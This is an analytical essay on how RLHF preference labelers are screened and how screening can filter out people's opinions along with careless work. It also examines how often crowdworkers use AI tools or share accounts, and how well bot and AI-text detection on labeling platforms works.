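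*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) comes closer, because it compares two real groups of workers on the same 209 pairs. One group was highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. They gave the same verdict 70% of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs. In most of their disagreements, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. If the trained staff were always right and the opposite verdicts were random, then by the formula, about a fifth more labels from the public would make up for those reversals. That would be a cheap alternative to training staff, but the comparison covers only labels, so the effect of the ties on a model is unknown.

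To test directly whether stricter selection produces a better model, researchers would hire two groups of workers from the same source, one with an entrance test and one without, and give both the same budget, including the cost of the test. They would train several models on each group's labels, because luck affects the outcome. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models with three to ten random seeds and kept the best. The researchers would then compare the finished models directly. If the better model's true win rate is 52%, they would need about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

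They would also have to decide who compares the two models. Judges who passed the same entrance test as the selected workers would probably favor the model trained on those workers' labels, and judges recruited without a test might favor the other model.

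## Whose preferences remain after the screening?

An entrance test can select for opinions as well as care. When researchers score applicants by how often their answers match the researchers' own, an applicant loses one point for either a careless mistake or a considered disagreement.

### Two groups who take equal care

Suppose a test has 20 pairs of answers. On some pairs, one answer is frank and the other gentle, as when a user asks whether a poem is good enough to publish. The researchers prefer frank answers. Some careful applicants agree with them on every pair. Others prefer gentle answers but agree on everything else. Both groups record their real preference 95% of the time. For comparison, some careless applicants share the researchers' tastes but slip on 20% of pairs. These are their chances of passing:

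| Applicant | Pass mark of 15 out of 20 | Pass mark of 18 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers frank answers | Almost 100% | 92% |
| Careful, prefers gentle answers, two such pairs on the test | 99% | 43% |
| Careful, prefers gentle answers, four such pairs on the test | 84% | 0.6% |
| Careless, prefers frank answers | 80% | 21% |

With four such pairs and the higher pass mark, a careless applicant with the right taste is more than 30 times as likely to pass as a careful one with the wrong taste. If 30% of careful applicants prefer gentle answers, even two pairs reduce their share to 17% among careful applicants who score 18 or more. The requester might then conclude from the labels that five in six careful people prefer frank answers.

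A longer test usually separates good workers from middling ones more reliably, but it makes this problem worse. If an applicant disagrees with the researchers on a share d of the items and slips on a share s, the expected share of matching answers is

$$(1-d)(1-s) + ds$$

With d at 0.1 and s at 0.05, that is 86%. On a 20-item test with a 90% pass mark, 43% of these applicants pass by luck. On a 100-item test with the same mark, only 4% pass, while the pass rate for careful people who agree with the researchers rises from 92% to 99%.

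Keeping only the pairs on which all the researchers agree doesn't screen out a taste they share. Four people who like frankness will also agree on pairs where the choice depends on it. It would help more to try the test on careful people outside the team and look for items that divide them.

### What is the worker there to do?

Whether the applicants who like gentle answers should have passed depends on what the requester wants from workers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that developers tend to run together:

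- **Extension.** Workers apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. If the developer thinks a worker got one wrong, there is no reason not to overrule the worker.
- **Evidence.** Workers' judgments are information about something other than the developer's opinion. It may be a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's view, such as whether people find a joke offensive.
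- **Authority.** Workers stand in for the public and help decide how the system should behave. The developer has reason to follow their decision even while disagreeing with it.

Coyne mostly discusses how to choose workers and check their labels. The last column of this table extends the argument to block lists:

| What workers provide | Who should get in | What justifies a block |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who answer as the developer would | Frequent divergence from the developer |
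| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Repeated factual errors |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who are good at judging what others think | Careless or dishonest work |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Careless or dishonest work |

A developer is right to fail people who prefer gentle answers if it wants workers to extend its own taste for frankness, but if it wants to find out what users like, failing them discards the information it is paying for. If workers are supposed to have authority, scoring them against the developer's answers amounts to deciding who may vote by how they would vote. For this reason, Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent.

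The same reasoning applies to agreement between workers. High agreement is a good sign when workers are meant to find a fact or imitate a developer's judgments. When they represent a divided public, they should disagree about as much as the public does, and a requester who blocks people for lowering kappa or alpha removes the disagreement the task was meant to measure.

Authority is the hardest of these roles to put into practice. Coyne accepts that a lone worker has none, but argues that a group can acquire it if its members are randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. People who sign up to a labeling marketplace are not a random sample of any wider population. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each worker separately. The developer still chooses which groups decide a label, and in what proportions, but the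 method makes that choice explicit.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their workers

The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's. Scoring candidate labelers against the researchers' rankings was consistent with that aim.

Screening workers by their agreement with researchers works only to the extent that the researchers agree with each other. In the summary project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the same comparisons. The margins of error overlap, but the workers had little left to learn about the researchers' shared preferences. When researchers disagree on an item, a candidate's score depends partly on which researcher wrote the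 answer key.

Coyne also accuses OpenAI of a minor case of "self-defeat", meaning that parts of its process worked against each other. OpenAI tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers, but it also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, as if it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. The charge seems a little harsh, since Coyne allows that a developer's own preference may be to track what other people find offensive. But the test did have a flaw of this kind, because Ouyang and colleagues scored candidates' flags against the researchers' own. A candidate who spotted a slur the researchers had missed would have lost a point.

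Anthropic took a different approach for its early assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked at their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, which was easy to assess by reading the conversations. They banned a few workers whose work was very poor, but did not filter workers by agreement. Workers could mostly decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful.

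Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations would also be better judges of answers. This may be wrong, since writing and judging are different skills. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That is a poor result if a developer wants workers to extend its researchers' judgment, but it is hard to interpret if the aim is independent evidence, because carelessness and independence would both lower the figure.

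Anthropic's approach did not produce a cross-section of the public either, because dropping the agreement test removes only one of the filters on people's views. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, so one person's preference for long answers could matter. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States, that 68% were white and that more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic first recruited them from Mechanical Turk's Masters, a group Amazon selects using unpublished criteria. Of OpenAI's workers, 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, about 75% were under 35, and about 90% had a degree.

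### People in the same country want different answers

A survey by Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, suggests that hiring in more countries isn't enough to get a wider range of views. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or a wedding toast.

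Three of the answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were ordinary and not political. A country quota would therefore have captured little of this variation. Hiring equal numbers in all five countries, then keeping only the applicants who match one team's answers, may produce five groups of like-minded people.

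The range within countries is probably somewhat exaggerated, however. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States. If the two dimensions had about equal numbers of requests, a typical American's score on each rests on fewer than three choices. Scores based on so few choices would vary considerably even if everyone had the same tastes.

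People in the United States chose the default answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. The survey doesn't establish why the rates differ. If the researchers' favorite answers resemble a model's default style, a test of agreement with them would probably pass more Americans than Indians.

A representative set of workers can still produce unrepresentative data, because workers can only choose from the answers they see. Across 21 models, four ordinary answers to the same request included one with traditional values 15% of the time and one that emphasized security 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method for the Community Alignment dataset. They removed workers for failed attention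 tests and poor explanations, but not for unusual choices, which suits a project meant to record different tastes.

### Checking workers against themselves

Requesters who don't want to grade opinions can show workers some pairs twice and check whether their answers match, which requires no answer key. In the example with frank and gentle answers, careful people of either taste would give the same answer to a repeated pair 90.5% of the time, compared with 68% for the careless applicants. With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 16 matches, about 96% of the careful applicants of either taste would pass, compared with 18% of the careless ones.

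Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to check whether a worker's answers are consistent. A requester can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or see whether the worker takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value. They tried the first two on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, they examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, usually because the content was trivial. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One worker gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced at first and evasive later.

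To study the effect of rewording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. One worker gave 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a worker's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

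A person who picks one answer three times out of four still has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. They suggest excluding or discounting answers with no preference behind them, but rewriting the question when the answers depend on its wording.

Consistency checks can't detect workers who understand the question differently from one another. If one worker takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent while answering different questions. Finding such differences takes interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to each item.

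The checks can also accidentally select for certain opinions, since workers in PluriHarms whose ratings were more consistent also rated requests as more harmful. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a requester should compare the average ratings of the people removed and the people kept before relying on such a filter.

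### Where strict screening is right

Some workers should still be excluded. If the question is whether a model gave the correct dose of a medicine, a worker who accepts ten times the safe amount is making a mistake, not contributing a neglected point of view. The requester should test for knowledge and set a high pass mark. Coyne adds that developers have no special insight into such questions, so the answer key should come from people who do. If the key were based on the developer's own guesses, a high pass mark wouldn't make the test accurate.

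Strict screening is also reasonable when written guidelines settle the answer. If a company's policy is that its model doesn't recommend individual stocks, workers who apply the policy are more useful than workers who follow their own judgment, even if that judgment is better. Another reason for strict screening is that a developer can't easily blame workers for what the model does if it selected them to follow its rules. It could do so more easily if it claimed to be deferring to the public.

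Coyne would even let the developer keep its test of frankness. Tone has no correct answer, and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, so they may hire people who share their taste. Coyne objects to describing the result as what people in general prefer. Coyne thinks the public should instead have a say on questions such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but that doesn't settle whether a model should refuse to discuss it.

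Since one answer can raise several of these questions, Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each. A requester could have one qualification for checking doses, with a hard test written by pharmacists, and another for rating tone, open to any careful person. Someone who failed the dose test could still rate tone. This costs more, and the developer has to decide how much each kind of label counts when an answer is accurate but unkind. Coyne doesn't say how to weight them, and points out that the same three models apply to that decision.

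### How often papers report screening

Readers can judge a selection method only if researchers describe it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published from 2018 to 2025. For details about screening, 87.5% of the model's answers matched the labels that people had agreed on.

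| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All labeling tasks | 766 | 1,901 |
| Tasks that used only crowdworkers | 358 | 476 |
| Tasks with reported screening of crowdworkers | 186 | 341 |

As a share of crowdworker tasks, reported screening rose from 52% to 72%. As a share of all tasks, it fell from 24% to 18% because researchers used crowdworkers less. Some of the screened workers may have been in mixed groups with experts or students, which the middle row leaves out, but even if every mixed group was screened, the share rose from 49% to 59%. Some researchers may also have screened workers without reporting it. "Screening" covers anything from a long exam to a minimum approval rate, so the counts don't measure how many tests compared applicants with the researchers.

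Papers report much less about the workers who remained after screening. They give workers' ages for 144 of the 2,667 tasks, gender for 165 and political orientation for 15. Researchers shouldn't collect sensitive details for every task, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge. A worker's politics are irrelevant to marking verbs, for example. But 543 of the tasks came from papers about subjective or social language, such as hate speech and political stance, where workers' politics could well affect the labels.

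Researchers could also report which test items the rejected applicants got wrong, which requires no personal data. Careless applicants' mistakes would be scattered across the test, while careful applicants who preferred gentle answers would nearly all miss the same few pairs.

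## Can lists keep out AI-written answers and false identities?

An allow list or block list is a list of accounts, so it works only if each account belongs to one person and that person does the work. Suppose Ana, who passed the entrance test in the earlier example, lends the account to a cousin, or pastes each pair of answers into a chatbot and copies its choice. The account keeps its "Passed" tag, so the task stays open to it. Gold items may not catch this, because they usually have clear answers that a chatbot or a capable cousin would also get right.

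### The 2023 estimate of AI use

The best-known figure for workers' use of AI, 33% to 46%, comes from an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people but easy with ChatGPT. Around June 1, 2023, they collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

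The researchers trained a small language model to detect AI-written summaries. Its training examples were summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed and summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The detector was right about 99% of the time on test summaries, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were new to it. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries from workers (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be AI-written. The well-known range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from using two different cutoffs, and sampling error widens it to between 20% and 61%.

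The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the detector labeled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that the detector rarely flags human writing, since one that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still label all five correctly about 8% of the time.

An experiment with one writing task that ChatGPT did well can't show how often Mechanical Turk workers used AI for other tasks. Yet The Next Web relied on one when it wrote, in its report on the site's closure, that up to 46% of workers were using AI to complete their tasks. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, object to a similar generalization. Webb and Tangney had judged only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents (2.6%) to be human, and readers applied that percentage to the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney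 had said that their study didn't assess all of the platform's data.

The EPFL team and others repeated the summary task on Prolific that July. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI. They then gave 720 workers different versions of the task. Estimated AI use was 28% with no restrictions and 16% when the page asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made little difference. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers who had left strong evidence of using ChatGPT, such as text copied from its web page, said they had used it.

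### One submission in a hundred

The most direct measurement since then is much lower. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of Prolific submissions, and they detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. However, 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

Of the workers who used AI, 21 produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, compared with six or seven each for the other 387. A block list with those 21 names would have prevented most of the AI use. But the published figures imply that even these workers used ChatGPT on only about one submission in 18, so a requester who sees one or two submissions from each person has little chance of identifying them. Platforms have all of a worker's submissions, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend that they combine warning signs across studies.

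The 1% could be too low, because about three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Asking workers whether they have used ChatGPT on a study probably won't reveal how many have. In a separate survey of 2,500 people on Prolific, about 63% used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the matched sample, that would be at least 43% of all workers. Only 11% said they had when asked directly, and a method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. The people who shared their histories may be unusual, and some workers may have forgotten a single question they looked up years ago, but the gap is large.

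Rates can be much higher on particular platforms and tasks. In the 2025 survey *A Penny for Your Prompts*, which required some written answers, Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. The Mechanical Turk workers all had at least 100 approved tasks, so an established record did not prevent the problem. When the researchers asked another 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, they flagged nobody, although a drop from four people to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the data.

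### Choices leave less evidence than writing

No published study seems to measure how often people who compare model outputs for pay ask an AI system to choose for them, but Sehgal and colleagues' data suggest that some do. About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions used AI for a choice, a rating or a short exact answer, and 55% used it for something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. Prolific's detector for AI-written text checks only free-text answers, so it can't catch a worker who clicks the answer a chatbot recommended.

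Researchers have looked for ways to detect AI use from the labels alone. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests one such method on toxicity labels and on comparisons of two model answers. The labels come from real datasets, but the researchers simulated the mix of good and bad labelers, so the results don't indicate how common AI use is.

Screening workers by how often they agree with one another can make the problem worse. Suppose honest workers split 60 to 40 on every pair, and 30% of all workers copy the same chatbot, which always picks the more popular answer. A worker who copies the chatbot agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 72% of the time, because some colleagues copy it too. An honest worker agrees with a colleague only 54% of the time, so a requester who drops the workers with the lowest agreement will mostly drop honest ones.

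Even when the trusted standard comes from people, a worker who secretly switched to a language model might look like someone whose work had improved. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowdworkers labeled a mixture of easy and ambiguous texts, with copying and pasting disabled. Language models agreed with the researchers' other human labelers about as well as those labelers agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers consistently agreed with those labelers less.

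### Who is using the account?

Platforms usually check identity when someone signs up. In its post from around 2020, Amazon said that Mechanical Turk workers in the United States gave tax information and official identification, which staff reviewed. Amazon also verified phone numbers and audited accounts for reused identities. It had not yet extended identity validation to all workers in other countries.

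Some people traded Mechanical Turk accounts anyway. Amazon said it worked with third parties to shut down websites used for this, and that it suspended anyone it caught sharing or trading accounts. It didn't say how many accounts were involved. Someone who buys an account also gets its approval rate and every tag on it, including any that took the original owner hours of testing to earn.

One person can hold several accounts. If a requester collects three labels per pair and takes the majority, someone who controls two of the three accounts decides the result alone. Agreement between labelers will also look higher than it is.

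Device signals can reveal both problems. Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*, a public dashboard for comparing platforms, lists several: repeated internet addresses, clusters of responses from one location, browser cookies, and device fingerprints. A fingerprint combines technical details of a device and its browser, so it can persist after a user clears the cookies. If two accounts share a fingerprint, one person may be using both, and an account that suddenly appears on a new device in another country may have a new user.

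All of these signals have innocent explanations. Roommates share an internet connection, students share library computers, and people travel or replace their laptops. The signals are good reasons to ask a worker for proof of identity, but weak grounds for removing someone without asking.

Identity checks and entrance tests also go out of date. An identity check shows who opened the account, and an entrance test shows what someone could do that day. Repeating the test shows that whoever now has the account can still do the work, possibly with a chatbot's help. Repeating the identity check at the start of a session shows who is there, but that person may open a chatbot later. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT.

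For this reason, platforms increasingly advertise checks that run while people work. In *MTurk Has Permanently Closed* (2026), CloudResearch promises to screen participants' behavior, devices and text in every study. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the platform has checked for non-human behavior on every question since February 2026.

### How well do the checks work?

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a passage. It works best on text similar to its training examples. The EPFL team built its own because GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, caught only six of ten summaries the team had made with ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector at the time recognized 26% of AI-written texts. Those products are old, but short answers still give a detector little text to analyze.

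Behavior logs can show that a worker pasted text, or that a paragraph appeared without any typing. In the 2023 work on Prolific, the detector flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest. But a log can't show where pasted text came from. Some people draft in a word processor, and dictation software can fill a box without keystrokes. Blocking paste makes AI less convenient to use, but it also removes one of the best signs that a worker used it.

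Some checks target AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey without a person. In one check, participants watch a short video and type the four numbers that appear. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video check. Those tests were run no later than March 2026, and newer agents probably do better. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested a set of checks on 3,242 Prolific participants and 360 runs by nine agents.

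Companies that sell access to workers report better results. Bradley says Prolific's bot checks were 100% accurate in internal testing. Prolific refunds twice the cost of a response if a requester finds that an agent wrote it. CloudResearch reports detecting 100% of AI bots in its tracking studies. A check that flagged everyone would also detect every bot, so that figure doesn't measure how many people the checks wrongly flag.

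### Most of the people a check flags may be honest

As with gold items, even a good check makes many false accusations when cheating is rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Take 10,000 accounts, 1% of them run by agents, and use the pass rates from the video check:

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,900 | 100 |
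| Fail one check | 198 | 83 |
| Fail two checks | 4 | 69 |

After one check, 70% of the accounts that fail belong to people. If the platform acts only on accounts that fail two checks, about 5% of those belong to people, but 31 agents stay in the pool.

Repeated checks protect most honest workers, as their supporters argue, but someone with poor eyesight may fail every video check. A second check of a different kind would be fairer to that person than repeating the first.

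Human review also helps when reviewers have concrete evidence to check. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two of 200 participants missed one of three attention checks. The researchers kept both after finding their other answers coherent and complete. Reviewers are much less useful when they have only the prose to judge, because people do only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-written text, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite.

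Experts can misread behavior logs too. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested from patterns in response times that bots had entered one of their own Prolific datasets. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that its evidence was insufficient, though it still considers agents a threat. Had the team rejected submissions based on those patterns, workers could have lost pay because of evidence the team later accepted was insufficient.

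Xu and Malkin paid everyone, even those they suspected. When one detector's score is the only evidence against a submission, it is probably best to pay the worker and leave the submission out of the data.

### Nine sources of workers compared

Since no check is reliable on its own, the choice of platform matters. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues compared nine online samples, totaling 13,053 people, on attention, effort, honesty, speeding, dropout and how well each sample represented the population.

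Samples with demographic quotas tended to be more representative, but their answers were often less valid. According to notes on the preprint posted on Fabio Giglietto's research site, Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect were in the top group for validity, while Lucid, a survey marketplace, and unfiltered Mechanical Turk were in the bottom group. Lucid was also among the most representative. A requester who wants to know what the public prefers may therefore have to collect more careless answers and then remove them.

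Two attention checks early in the survey improved validity without making the samples less representative. According to the notes, the average score rose from 0.771 to 0.822, and the weakest samples improved the most.

CloudResearch now cites the study as evidence that Connect has the best response quality. But according to the notes, the fieldwork took place between June 2022 and November 2023, when few workers could have used an AI agent to fill in a survey. Xu and Malkin also point out that language models can pass ordinary attention checks. The ranking is good evidence of how careful people were on each platform at that time, but much weaker evidence of which platform now keeps out AI.

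### When does AI help spoil a label?

AI help spoils a preference label if the requester wants to know what the worker prefers. If Ana copies a chatbot's choice between a frank answer and a gentle one, the requester records that choice as Ana's preference. AI help also spoils labels meant as an independent check on a model. RLTHF sends people only the pairs GPT-4o is likely to get wrong, so a worker who asked GPT-4o would often return the mistake the requester was paying to correct.

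When a question has a right answer, using an AI model may improve a worker's label. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, GPT-4's scores agreed with the experts' scores far more closely than those of the workers on the allow list did, so workers who copied GPT-4 would have submitted better scores. But the requester could have bought those scores directly from OpenAI. Paying a person makes sense if that person checks the model's answer against a source and sometimes overrules it.

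Whether AI use is a problem in writing tasks also depends on what the data is for. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but were much more similar to one another. They might suit someone who needs accurate summaries, but someone studying how people summarize could not use them. Directly asking workers not to use AI also reduced the number of key terms in their summaries, even in those the detector classified as human-written.

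Some requesters appear to let labelers use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose guidelines for human labelers covered the use of language models and web search. Using these tools is reasonable for checking whether an answer's claims are true, but riskier for deciding which answer is nicer to read.

Requesters can set a separate rule on AI use for each step of a task. Community Alignment, for example, required workers to give their reasons in English. A worker in Brazil who picks an answer, writes the reason in Portuguese and has a model translate it has still supplied a real preference. The instructions could allow workers to use a model for translation and fact-checking but forbid asking it which answer to choose. Requesters could also ask workers to report any help they used, and promise not to withhold pay from those who report it honestly.
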